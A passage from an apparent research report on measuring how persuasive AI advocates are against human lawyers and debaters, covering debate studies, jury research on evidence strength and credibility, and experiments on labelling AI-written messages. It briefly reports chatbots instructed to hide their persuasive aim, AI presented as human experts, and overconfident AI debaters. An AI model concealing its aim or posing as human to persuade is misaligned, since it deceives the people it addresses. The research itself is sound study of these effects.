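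GPT-4 also wrote less than the humans did, because Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the volume of text can't explain why it was as persuasive as they were. This suggests that an AI can do reasonably well in a short exchange. It is consistent with the finding that length and speed were decisive against elite debaters, since GPT-4 was facing untrained people with a few minutes to type.

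### Debates before a separate audience

IBM's Project Debater was an early attempt to build an AI that could debate a person in front of an audience. It drew on millions of stored newspaper articles and Wikipedia entries. In February 2019, it argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, before about 800 people. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then they alternated four-minute speeches and each finished with a two-minute statement, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*.

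The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was the side that gained more votes. Natarajan won because support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 percent, while opposition rose from 13 to 30 percent. If the audience had been a jury deciding by majority at the end, Project Debater's side would have won comfortably. Counting the change in votes corrects for the audience's initial opinions, but it can penalise the side that starts ahead, which has fewer people to win over and more to lose. With one debate and no side swap, we can't tell how much of the result came from Natarajan's skill.

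Noam Slonim, who led the project, said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that audiences were also asked which side had better enriched their knowledge. Project Debater scored significantly higher on this question in almost all its debates with humans. It lost votes in the 2019 debate even though it taught the audience more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the persuaders who gave the most information tended to change the most minds. One possible reason for the difference is that Natarajan could tell the audience why the information didn't settle the question.

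The 2019 system also did slightly worse than expert debaters on average when 15 people scored speeches on almost 80 topics, although it had won one debate in 2018 and nearly tied another. Its opening speeches were strong, but it had more trouble with the exchange that followed. These results have little bearing on current models, which can respond to an opponent far more flexibly.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring AI's advantage over human persuaders when an opponent argues back. It reports on 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people read an anonymised version of each debate, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

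Llama won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. A hundred debates with one result each would give a whole-number percentage, so 51.2 percent is presumably the share of the 500 individual ratings that Llama won. Those ratings are not fully independent, because each debate received five of them. If the five raters usually agreed, the margin of error would be close to 10 points either way. The ranking is also uncertain, because the human debaters each took part in only about five debates.

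If Llama argued each side of the questions equally often, its win rate would imply an average contested advantage of about 1 point over a debater as skilled as its opponents. An advantage or disadvantage of several points would also fit the data. The result is good evidence that a 2024 model could argue about as well as experienced debaters in written debates, but it doesn't show whether a model from late 2026 would beat them.

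Llama generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. The two scored about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. They were also about equally convincing, so Llama gained few extra wins from its better presentation.

The raters said who had won the debate, which is a different task from a juror's. Suttle and Lillis point out that a debate judge assesses the arguments, while a legal decision-maker has to decide the question itself. A person can think one side argued better and still believe the other. The raters' own opinions did tend to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that was Llama or a human, which suggests that the two judgments are related. But raters might have been persuaded by the debater they thought was better, or might have called a debater better because they found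 the argument persuasive. A jury evaluation can avoid this problem by asking only for a verdict.

### Rounds that an AI judged

DeepDebater won 17 of 20 rounds of policy debate against human-written material, which looks much more impressive than Llama's record. But Roush and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini, judge the rounds from transcripts. When they later gave the same transcripts to two other models, DeepDebater's win rate was 80 percent with Claude and 83 percent with GPT-4.1.

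The three AI judges mostly agreed, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model, but they could still share a preference that humans lack. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and humans assess debate speeches, and found that larger models could approximate individual human judgments in some respects but differed substantially in their overall judging behaviour. An 85 percent win rate with Gemini as the judge might therefore be much higher or lower with a human panel.

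The human side was also at a disadvantage. In each round, it consisted of a prewritten opening case, so no human debater could adapt to DeepDebater's arguments, while DeepDebater wrote every speech with access to the full transcript. Gemini often praised DeepDebater's thorough line-by-line rebuttals, the part of a debate where a live opponent would have mattered most.

In a smaller test, five debate coaches compared three arguments by DeepDebater with three by humans, without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the quality of DeepDebater's arguments 4.3 out of 5 and the human arguments 3.7. This suggests that DeepDebater prepares good material. But with only six arguments, the difference might depend on which ones the researchers happened to draw. The coaches were also rating arguments rather than deciding a debate.

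### Comparisons closer to a trial

In the 2024 mock trial in Sydney, a lawyer beat a person who represented themselves with the help of AI, with a law professor as the judge. According to Artificial Lawyer, the professor thought the losing side did an impressive job of building coherent arguments that dealt accurately with the evidence, despite some technical problems with the case. He also called the winning lawyer very well prepared. A single trial can't separate the AI's contribution from that of the person using it.

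Newer research on debates in which an opponent argues back has mostly put AI systems on both sides, as Suttle and Lillis did, so it can't show how AI compares with human advocates. In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also used language models as the debaters, and told them that winning was the primary objective and that they could not concede.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations about political issues with 76,977 people. Models instructed to provide facts and evidence were more persuasive than those that used other strategies, including storytelling. A trial-advocacy teacher writing for Temple Law School asked one of the leading researchers whether this also holds for advocates in court, where jurors can't talk back.

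David Rand, a co-author of the study, replied that his team had not directly tested it but that he saw "every reason to expect that the same would be true", provided jurors pay attention. He referred to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people who think carefully about a message respond mainly to its content, while people who don't are swayed more by other cues. He thinks facts are the best way to change an attentive person's mind for good.

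Rand was answering a question about what kind of argument works. He did not say that an AI would out-argue a lawyer. The teacher took his answer as advice for human lawyers to keep telling stories that help jurors organise the evidence, but to use facts to win over the sceptical ones. In the roofing case, the photographs help the homeowner and the date of the storm helps the roofer, so a jury that responds to facts could side with either.

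Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about courts. They listed courtrooms among the face-to-face settings where humans might be more or less persuasive than in text, because rapport and the speaker's standing may count for more there. They also cited evidence that these factors may matter less than people expect, such as research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing.

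The AI systems clearly beat elite debaters in conversation, while Llama only tied with experienced debaters when they could argue back. These results don't show that an opponent cancels out the AI's advantage, because the studies also used different generations of models and different people, and one measured changes in opinion while the other measured who won. A current model might have won most of Belluzzo and colleagues' debates. To find out what difference an opponent makes, researchers would need to test the same model and the same humans in both settings.

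The table summarises the comparisons that included human persuaders or their work. It leaves out the Sydney trial, which was a single case.

| Study and AI system | Who was persuaded | Who argued back | Human persuaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Debater, 2019 debate | Live audience of about 800 | The other debater | One champion debater | The human gained more votes |
| Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 | The opponent in the debate | The person being persuaded | Untrained online participants | No clear difference without personal information; with it, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of untied comparisons |
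| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz takers | Nobody except the listener | Online participants with a cash incentive | Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with AI and 59.9% with humans |
| Roush and colleagues, DeepDebater | An AI judge | Nobody live; humans wrote the opposing case in advance | Authors of existing debate cases | AI won 85% of 20 rounds |
| Belluzzo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B | Five raters per debate | The other debater | 20 experienced debaters | AI won 51.2% of the time |
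| Hackenburg and colleagues, several models from 2024 to 2026 | Online participants | Nobody except the listener | Amateurs, elite debaters and professional canvassers | AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, but tied with coached ones at human length and speed |

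## Choosing cases: how much advocates matter when evidence is strong or close

Even the best advocate can't do much with a hopeless case. If a clear video shows the defendant climbing through the window, the jury will convict no matter who speaks for the defence. A test based on that case would show no difference between AI and human advocates. If researchers choose only cases that could go either way, they will find a bigger difference than most clients could expect.

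The log-odds model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an AI has a skill effect of 0.66 over the human it replaces in every case. A side that would win 50 percent of the time with the human wins 66 percent with the AI, a gain of 16 points. A side that would win 90 percent of the time gains only 5 points, and one that would win 10 percent gains 8. In a test of only even cases, the AI's contested advantage would be 16 points. If only a fifth of the cases were even and the rest favoured one side by 90 to 10, it would be about 8 points.

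### How often judges and juries disagree

How often a judge and a jury disagree after hearing the same trial is a rough guide to how many real cases are close. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel collected reports from 555 judges on 3,576 criminal trials in the 1950s. They counted each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal, and found that judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of trials. In 19 percent, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, and in 3 percent, the jury convicted a defendant whom the judge would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues counted hung juries the same way in their four courts almost 50 years later, and found agreement in 75 percent of trials.

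Kalven and Zeisel attributed only 6 percent of the disagreements between judge and jury to unequal lawyers or to facts that only the judge knew. That is about 1 percent of all trials. But the figure is based on the judges' explanations, and it leaves out trials in which one lawyer persuaded both the judge and the jury.

Eisenberg and colleagues also had judges and jurors rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. The table groups the trials by the judge's rating and then by the jurors' average rating. Ratings of 1 or 2 count as weak and 6 or 7 as strong.

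| Prosecution evidence | Disagreements, by the judge's rating | Disagreements, by the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 of 26 trials (19%) | 11 of 29 trials (38%) |
| Medium | 45 of 149 trials (30%) | 47 of 149 trials (32%) |
| Strong | 16 of 113 trials (14%) | 5 of 97 trials (5%) |

Disagreement was at least twice as common with medium evidence as with strong evidence, no matter who rated the evidence. Jurors convicted in 95 of the 97 trials where they thought the evidence was strong. The results for weak evidence depend heavily on who rated it, and there were few such trials.

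Verdicts changed most sharply around the middle of the scale. Juries convicted about half the time when the judge rated the evidence 4, and nearly 80 percent of the time when the judge rated it 5. An advocate who can make the evidence seem slightly stronger or weaker probably has the most to gain in this range.

Neither set of ratings measures the evidence alone, because everyone had already heard the lawyers. A good defence lawyer could have lowered a rating from 6 to 4. The jurors also filled in their questionnaires after the verdict, so those who voted to acquit may have remembered the evidence as weaker than it had seemed at the time.

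Researchers can't find close cases simply by choosing long or technical ones, because a complicated case isn't necessarily close. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that the complexity of the evidence or the law explained disagreements between judges and juries. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that in Kalven and Zeisel's survey of judges about personal injury trials, judges and juries agreed about as often in difficult cases as in easy ones.

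### The liberation hypothesis

Kalven and Zeisel thought jurors generally follow clear evidence. When the evidence could support either verdict, jurors have more freedom to act on other things, such as sympathy for the defendant or dislike of the law. This idea became known as the liberation hypothesis. Kalven and Zeisel were writing about jurors' values, but the idea might also apply to advocates, whose skill would then matter most in close cases.

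Devine and colleagues (2009) tested the hypothesis by surveying the judges, lawyers and jurors in nearly 200 criminal trials. *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* (2023), an article for teachers of trial advocacy, summarises their results. Guilty verdicts were more common when the charge was more serious, when the judge reported substantial pretrial publicity, and when the legal professionals rated the case as more complex. As the hypothesis predicts, several factors other than the evidence correlated strongly with the verdict in ambiguous cases with moderately strong prosecution evidence.

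Other studies give the hypothesis mixed support. *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* examined sexual assault trials in Indianapolis and found that factors other than the evidence mattered mainly when the prosecution had little hard evidence. It described earlier tests as mixed and unpersuasive. Farrell and Givelber later used the same court data as Eisenberg and colleagues and found that factors other than the evidence affected judges as well as juries. The pattern was more complex than the hypothesis suggests.

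Some of the support may also come from arithmetic. If 98 percent of juries convict when the evidence is strong, nothing can correlate strongly with their verdicts, because the verdicts hardly vary. The imaginary AI at the start of this section gained 16 points in even cases but only 5 in cases it was already likely to win, although its skill effect was 0.66 in both.

The liberation hypothesis goes further, claiming that other influences themselves weaken as the evidence becomes clearer. To test this for advocates, researchers can estimate the skill effect separately for close and one-sided cases. If the effect is about 0.66 in both, advocates influence jurors equally in both kinds of case, and clear evidence just leaves less room for the verdict to change. If it falls to 0.2 in one-sided cases, advocates have less influence on jurors when the evidence is clear, and researchers could not use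 results from close cases to predict results in one-sided ones.

### What random assignment shows about real lawyers

Courts that assign lawyers at random give a better idea of how much lawyers matter. Using random assignment in Philadelphia, Anderson and Heaton estimated that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points. When they ignored the random assignment and only adjusted for differences between defendants, as most earlier studies had done, the estimate fell to 5 points, because differences in who got which lawyer hid most of the effect.

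Some of their evidence comes close to running the same case with two different advocates. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. Twenty-five of the defendants with public defenders were acquitted on every charge, compared with 16 of those with appointed lawyers. Both defendants in a case would have faced the same police work and many of the same witnesses. But codefendants can play different parts in a crime, and some had changed lawyers since the random assignment. A separate analysis of codefendants, which relied on the random assignment, put the reduction in life sentences at 21 percentage points.

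*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared individual lawyers within the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office assigned lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would come up. The study covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases that opened between 2003 and 2005. Overall, 39 percent of defendants went to prison or jail. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th.

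The true gap may be somewhat smaller than 14 points. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, and with that many, luck alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles even if all the lawyers were equally good. Abrams and Yoon's statistical tests show that the lawyers differed by more than chance would explain. But if the 14-point figure includes the effect of luck, the true gap is probably closer to 10 or 11 points. The incarceration rate is the safer result to use because the paper gives two different figures for the corresponding gap in sentence length, 1.2 months and 5.8 months.

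Experience explained part of the difference. A lawyer with ten more years in the office than a first-year lawyer obtained sentences 17 percent shorter on average. The ranking of a lawyer's law school made no statistically significant difference.

Far fewer than 5 percent of the Las Vegas office's felony cases went to trial, so the lawyers' influence must have come mainly from negotiation, preparation and advice rather than from persuading a jury. For example, clients of more experienced lawyers were less likely to plead guilty to the original charge instead of a reduced one.

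In Philadelphia, about 80 percent of defendants were found guilty of something, whether they had a public defender or an appointed lawyer, but public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often. Anderson and Heaton infer that public defenders must have lost a smaller share of the cases they took to trial. They may have argued better or been better at choosing which cases to try. In interviews, lawyers and judges also told Anderson and Heaton that appointed lawyers prepared less. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire expert witnesses, while public defenders had some funds of their own.

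These results help us judge whether an evaluation's result is plausible, but they don't predict how much an AI would gain by arguing better from a fixed file. In Philadelphia, having public defenders rather than appointed lawyers handle the whole defence lowered the murder conviction rate by an estimated 11 points. If an evaluation found that changing only the speeches shifted the conviction rate by 25 points, the likely explanation would be either that the AI was much further ahead of the human than the public defenders were of the appointed lawyers, or that the cases were much closer than ordinary ones.

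Neither study recorded how strong the evidence was, so they can't show whether lawyers matter more in close cases. They also looked only at the defence. Anderson and Heaton cite *Slipping Away from Justice* (Shinall, 2010), which found that the prosecutor's skill mattered more than the defence lawyer's. An evaluation should therefore report an AI's advantage for each side as well as the average.

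### Testing the cases before the advocates

To find out how strong each case is, researchers can first test it without advocates. They give the evidence and legal instructions, but no speeches, to people like those who will decide the main trials. The share of verdicts for each side measures how strongly the case favors that side. If the decision-maker is a language model, researchers can run it many times on the same evidence and instructions.

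Verdicts are a better measure than ratings of how likely the defendant is to be guilty, because the same rating can lead to different verdicts under different standards of proof. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a survey in which judges said that proof beyond reasonable doubt required 89 percent certainty and the ordinary civil standard 61 percent. The 25 jurors in the survey gave almost the same figure for both, 79 and 77 percent. The sample of jurors is small, but the result is a good reason to use the same instructions in the pretest and the main trials.

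A pretest can make a case look more one-sided than it is. In the roofing case, readers might not notice that the photographs date from the week after the storm until the roofer's lawyer points it out. Even if 85 percent of pretest readers side with the homeowner, a good advocate might still win for the roofer. Finding details that readers missed is part of the skill the evaluation is meant to measure, so researchers should keep some cases that look one-sided.

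They should also include the full range of evidence strength. One approach is to use many different cases. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* did this on a small scale, with three civil cases. Participants found the plaintiff's evidence more persuasive in two of them and the defendant's more persuasive in the third, a medical malpractice case. But cases also differ in subject, length and how sympathetic the parties are, so a larger advantage in one case might have nothing to do with the strength of the evidence.

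Researchers can also write several versions of the same case. In the roofing dispute, a neighbour might testify that the leak began before the storm, that they aren't sure when it began, or that it began afterwards. Changing what a witness says is better than adding new kinds of evidence. Devine and colleagues found that juries convicted more often when the prosecution presented a wider variety of evidence, however strong the participants thought it was, so adding a document and an expert could change the verdict for reasons other than the strength of the case.

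*A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* suggests a way to present the results. In one of its experiments, 5,468 people each read a short scenario and made one yes-or-no decision. The scenarios stated the strength of the evidence as a probability, from 20 to 100 percent, so the researchers could examine how decisions varied with it. Researchers evaluating advocates could plot a side's win rate against its share of the pretest verdicts, with one curve for human advocates and one for the AI. The vertical distance between the curves is the AI's contested advantage at each level of evidence strength.

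Researchers need a separate pretest to measure the strength of each case. The human curve comes from trials in which humans argue both sides, and using those same trials to measure case strength would create a false pattern. If a human prosecutor happened to lose a few more trials than usual, the case would look weak for the prosecution and the AI's gain over that human would look large. Across many cases, the AI would seem to help most when the evidence was weak, even if its advantage was the same everywhere.

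Chance affects the pretest too. With 100 readers, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If researchers test 200 cases and keep the 20 closest to an even split, some of those 20 will actually lean one way and will have split readers evenly only by chance. Researchers will be able to identify these cases from the human trials.

To get a single figure for a client or a court, researchers need to weight the results by the mix of cases that client or court handles. Judges rated the evidence as weak in 9 percent of the trials in Eisenberg and colleagues' study, medium in 52 percent and strong in 39 percent. An AI that added 14 points in medium cases and 4 points in the others would add about 9 points across that mix.

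Another court might have a different mix of strong and close cases. Judges and juries agreed in 89 percent of trials in Phoenix but only 64 percent in Washington, and Eisenberg and colleagues caution that the difference may partly reflect the kinds of cases that reached trial. Disputes that go to trial also differ from those that settle, so an AI that handled every dispute, including those that now end in a guilty plea, would face a different range of evidence from the one in the surveys.

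### Where the cases come from

Split appeals, like the ones Suttle and Lillis used, are a convenient source of hard legal questions. The judges' opinions set out the facts and the best arguments for each side, so researchers don't have to invent them. But a case that divided judges won't necessarily divide other decision-makers. Several models in Suttle and Lillis's study clearly favored one party in most of the appeals, so researchers need to pretest cases even when the court was split.

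Appeals also have two disadvantages. They mostly concern questions of law and take the facts as settled, so they don't test whether an advocate can cast doubt on a witness. They also have no known right answer, only a record of which side got more votes. If an AI often wins when arguing the side that originally lost, it may be misleading the decision-maker, or it may have found a better argument than the original lawyers did.

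Puzzles with known solutions, such as detective stories or the questions that Khan and colleagues used, let researchers tell these apart and estimate the truth advantage. Researchers can add or remove clues to make the truth easier or harder to defend. Strong evidence doesn't always point to the truth, so it is worth including some puzzles in which most pretest readers choose the wrong suspect. An advocate who persuades people to abandon a popular but false answer is helping them, even though the evidence seems to favour the other side.

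The weakness of puzzles is that their authors plant the clues, usually to point to one solution. Real evidence contains gaps and irrelevant details, and witnesses can be honest but mistaken. An AI that spots planted clues well might do less well with an ordinary case file.

Adapted real trials are the most realistic of these sources, since they include conflicting testimony and evidence that nobody arranged for a reader. In most cases the truth is not on record, and the jury's verdict is an unreliable substitute because the original lawyers may have influenced it. Researchers also have to cut days of testimony to what participants can read or watch in about an hour, and each cut can help one side. They should pretest the shortened version, whatever the full trial's result.

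The AI's training data may include the outcome of any published case. The AI might repeat the winning argument from a famous judgment or name the murderer, while its human opponent has to work from the file. Language models that act as decision-makers may also have been trained on the result. Changing names and dates helps, but a model might still match the facts to the original case, so at least some cases should be new.

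Most evaluations could sensibly use adapted trials for the main estimate and a smaller set of new puzzles to measure how much being right helps. Split appeals are more suitable when advocates will argue about the law before judges. Researchers should report results for each source separately, because an overall average would depend on how many cases of each kind they happened to include.

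## Separating the speaker's credibility from the argument

An AI advocate might win more often than a human because its arguments are better or because jurors find it more trustworthy. The difference could matter to a client because an advantage that comes from seeming trustworthy could disappear as soon as a court tells jurors that an AI wrote the speech, or the opponent catches the AI in a mistake.

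In the roofing case, jurors might distrust the homeowner's lawyer, the neighbour who says when the leak began, or the claim that the roofer left the gap. The credibility of an advocate, a witness or a claim can affect that of the others. If the lawyer exaggerates, jurors may doubt an honest neighbour. But they may still believe a claim from a lawyer they distrust if a photograph clearly supports it.

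Jury research on credibility is mostly about witnesses. Jurors have to rely on a witness for facts they can't check. But they know that an advocate's job is to argue for one side, and they can compare the advocate's argument with the evidence. Seeming credible may therefore help an advocate less than it helps a witness.

### Speech style, credentials and pay

Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *Power of Language*, studied how witnesses talk using more than 150 hours of tape from every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. Some speakers use what researchers call powerless speech, with hedges ("sort of"), intensifiers ("really") and hesitations ("um"). Powerful speech avoids these features and generally makes a better impression. Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978) had participants evaluate testimony from court transcripts. According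 to *Differences between speech patterns of men and women portrayed in the media*, they concluded that the style affected how credible and attractive the speaker seemed.

*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers in a simulated trial seemed most authoritative when they used few hedges and hesitations, and that both also affected how guilty participants thought the defendant was. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* found that the influence of hesitations on listeners' attitudes depended on how expert the speaker was.

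Word-for-word transcripts of speech contain fillers such as "um" that typed text lacks, so comparing an AI's text with a transcript of a lawyer speaking would give the AI an advantage unrelated to its argument. Presentation can matter even when both sides are heard. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tactics such as jargon and extra length shifted human verdicts in AI debates by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

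Credentials seem to matter most when jurors can't follow the testimony. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), 54 mock jurors watched a one-hour video of a civil trial about whether PCBs, which are industrial chemicals, had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert had either a prestigious or a more modest career, and used either plain words such as "liver disease" or technical ones such as "hepatomegaly". The company's expert was always prestigious and hard to follow, and neither side cross-examined.

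When the worker's expert was hard to follow, 91 percent of mock jurors sided with the worker if the expert was prestigious and 64 percent if he was not. When the expert spoke plainly, 64 percent sided with the worker if the expert was prestigious and 83 percent if he was not. The researchers had not expected the less prestigious expert to do better, and the difference between 64 and 83 percent was not statistically significant.

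The verdicts are weaker evidence than the article suggests. The groups had only 12 to 16 people, so 91 and 64 percent correspond to about 11 of 12 votes and 10 of 16. Fisher's exact test on those votes gives a P value of about 0.18, while the article reports 0.001. The mock jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the illness show a clearer pattern. When the testimony was technical, they averaged 96 percent for the prestigious expert and 49 percent for the other, compared with 53 and 70 percent when it was plain.

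High pay can count against an expert witness. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) found that mock jurors tended to see experts who testified often for high fees as hired guns. One of its three experiments varied pay and credentials independently, using complex scientific testimony in a civil case. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the research, reported that both had more influence when the testimony was complex.

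An AI advocate has no career or fee to mention, but telling jurors that an AI wrote the speech could influence them in a similar way. If so, the label should matter more in a case about toxic chemicals than in one about a leaking roof. Researchers could test this by writing a plain and a technical version of the same case, as Cooper and colleagues did, and comparing the label's effect in each.

### Confidence helps until someone finds a mistake

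Confident witnesses generally seem more credible, but they can also lose more credibility when they are shown to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments. In the second, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible, as the British Psychological Society reported.

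Both witnesses had made a mistake unrelated to the accident, but only the confident witness had been sure of the mistaken claim. The two therefore differed in calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. Credibility depended on whether the witness had been justified in believing what they said.

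Discounting badly calibrated speakers may take some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults did this but children aged five and six did not. Jurors struggling to follow a long, technical argument might also fail to do it.

A one-sided test of an AI advocate can measure the benefit of sounding confident but miss most of the harm from being caught in a mistake. Suppose a confident style wins 58 percent of the time when no mistake is exposed and 40 percent when one is, while a cautious style wins 50 percent either way. Listeners on their own rarely notice false claims, so they might catch a mistake in 5 percent of trials, and the confident style would win about 57 percent. If an opponent exposed a mistake in half the trials, the confident style would win 49 percent, slightly less than the cautious style.

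These numbers are invented, and an advocate might lose less than a witness would. Jurors expect advocates to sound sure, and they may blame a mistake on the client. But some AI debaters are overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that language models overestimated their chances of winning. This error is easy to detect when a model debates a copy of itself, because its true chance is 50 percent. A model that expects to win may not sound certain to a jury, so researchers should also check how often an AI's most confident statements about the case are wrong.

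### What happens when listeners know that an AI wrote the message

Labelling a message as AI-written usually makes little difference to how much it persuades people about policy. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The effect was about 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one (confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger).

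The result was similar in conversation. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. Calling GPT-4o an "expert" instead of an AI made no significant difference to how much their confidence in the belief fell. The deception only partly worked, since 21 percent of the expert group suspected they were talking to an AI.

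Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 points when they thought it was a person. The researchers suggest that people may be warier of AI on health matters, or may have become warier since the earlier study. However, they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and made no similar exclusion in the AI group. The participants who remained may therefore have been more trusting than the AI group.

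A label can also affect how people judge reasoning. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Comments with logical fallacies averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. The labels made little difference to ratings of sound comments. Since the AI-labelled and unlabelled fallacious comments scored similarly, people seem to have been lenient towards supposed humans rather than harsh towards supposed AI. A false human label might therefore help an AI advocate most when its reasoning is bad.

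Jurors also know that the speaker is trying to persuade them, while people in most chatbot experiments do not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of this knowledge on 1,500 UK adults. A chatbot arguing for a policy moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with an AI label. When the label also disclosed the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. The AI label alone probably made little difference because at least 98 percent of participants in every group could already tell they were talking to an AI.

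Part of that drop may have been a reaction to the instructions, which told the chatbot to hide its aim. Still, the result suggests an AI might persuade jurors less than it persuades people in an ordinary chat. A human advocate would face the same suspicion, so it is unclear whether the AI's lead would shrink.

An opponent in court could also attack the AI's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, came close to testing this with 2,144 Americans. Some of them read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before talking to it about an economic misconception they held. The strongest version of this warning made the conversation 28 percent less persuasive (95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 40 percent), and participants argued back more.

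*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general attack on credibility, which had less effect. Participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics, and some first read a warning that AI can be biased or make things up. The warning lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In a second experiment, correcting the article's content did reduce its influence. An advocate facing an AI may therefore do better to rebut its argument than to tell jurors not to trust AI.

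None of these label and warning experiments included anyone arguing the other side. Labels may work differently when people compare an AI with a human, as a jury would if it heard an AI on one side and a lawyer on the other. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

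### What credibility ratings can and can't show

To measure how jurors see an advocate, researchers can adapt the Witness Credibility Scale, a questionnaire for rating expert witnesses. It has 20 items, five each for knowledge, likeability, trustworthiness and confidence. Its developers used ratings from 264 undergraduates to build it, and in five further studies its scores differed between videotaped experts who testified in different ways.

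The separate scores are more useful than a single question about credibility. Jurors might rate an AI as more knowledgeable than a lawyer but less likeable, and an overall score would hide both differences. The total is also a poor measure for testing whether confidence makes an advocate more credible, because it already includes confidence.

A more confident speaker isn't always more credible, even before anyone finds a mistake. *365 Expert Witness & Credibility* (Cantalupo) summarises an experiment in which 300 undergraduates watched an expert witness testify with low, medium or high confidence. Medium confidence produced the highest credibility ratings. *The Observed Witness Efficacy Scale* (Cramer, DeCoster and colleagues, 2013) introduces a measure of delivery with separate scores for poise and communication style. The two scores related differently to credibility, agreement with the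 witness and the verdict.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. *A Confidence-Credibility Model of Expert Witness Persuasion* (Cramer, DeCoster and colleagues, 2011) applied this to witnesses, with credibility as the link between confidence and persuasion. The same kind of analysis could estimate how far credibility ratings account for an AI advocate winning more often than human advocates.

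But persuasion can also raise credibility ratings. Suppose an AI persuades 60 of 100 jurors and a human persuades 50 of another 100, purely because the AI has a better argument. Afterwards, every juror who agreed with the advocate rates the advocate's credibility 6 out of 7, and everyone else rates it 4. The AI averages 5.2 and the human 5.0. Jurors who gave the same rating also voted the same way, whichever advocate they heard, so the analysis would wrongly attribute the AI's whole lead to credibility rather than to its better argument.

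Ballot and colleagues ran an analysis of this kind. Participants rated their supposedly human partner as more neutral than the AI, and this difference accounted for about 3.9 points of the human label's 5.9-point advantage. But they gave the ratings after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have inferred from this that their partner was fair. Asking for ratings before the verdict would help only a little, because jurors start forming a view while the advocate is speaking.

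Spearing and colleagues show why it is safer to change credibility directly. Their warning lowered trust in AI, yet people kept relying on the article. If the researchers had only measured trust and correlated it with reliance, they might have concluded that trust mattered more than it did.

### Varying the true author and the stated author

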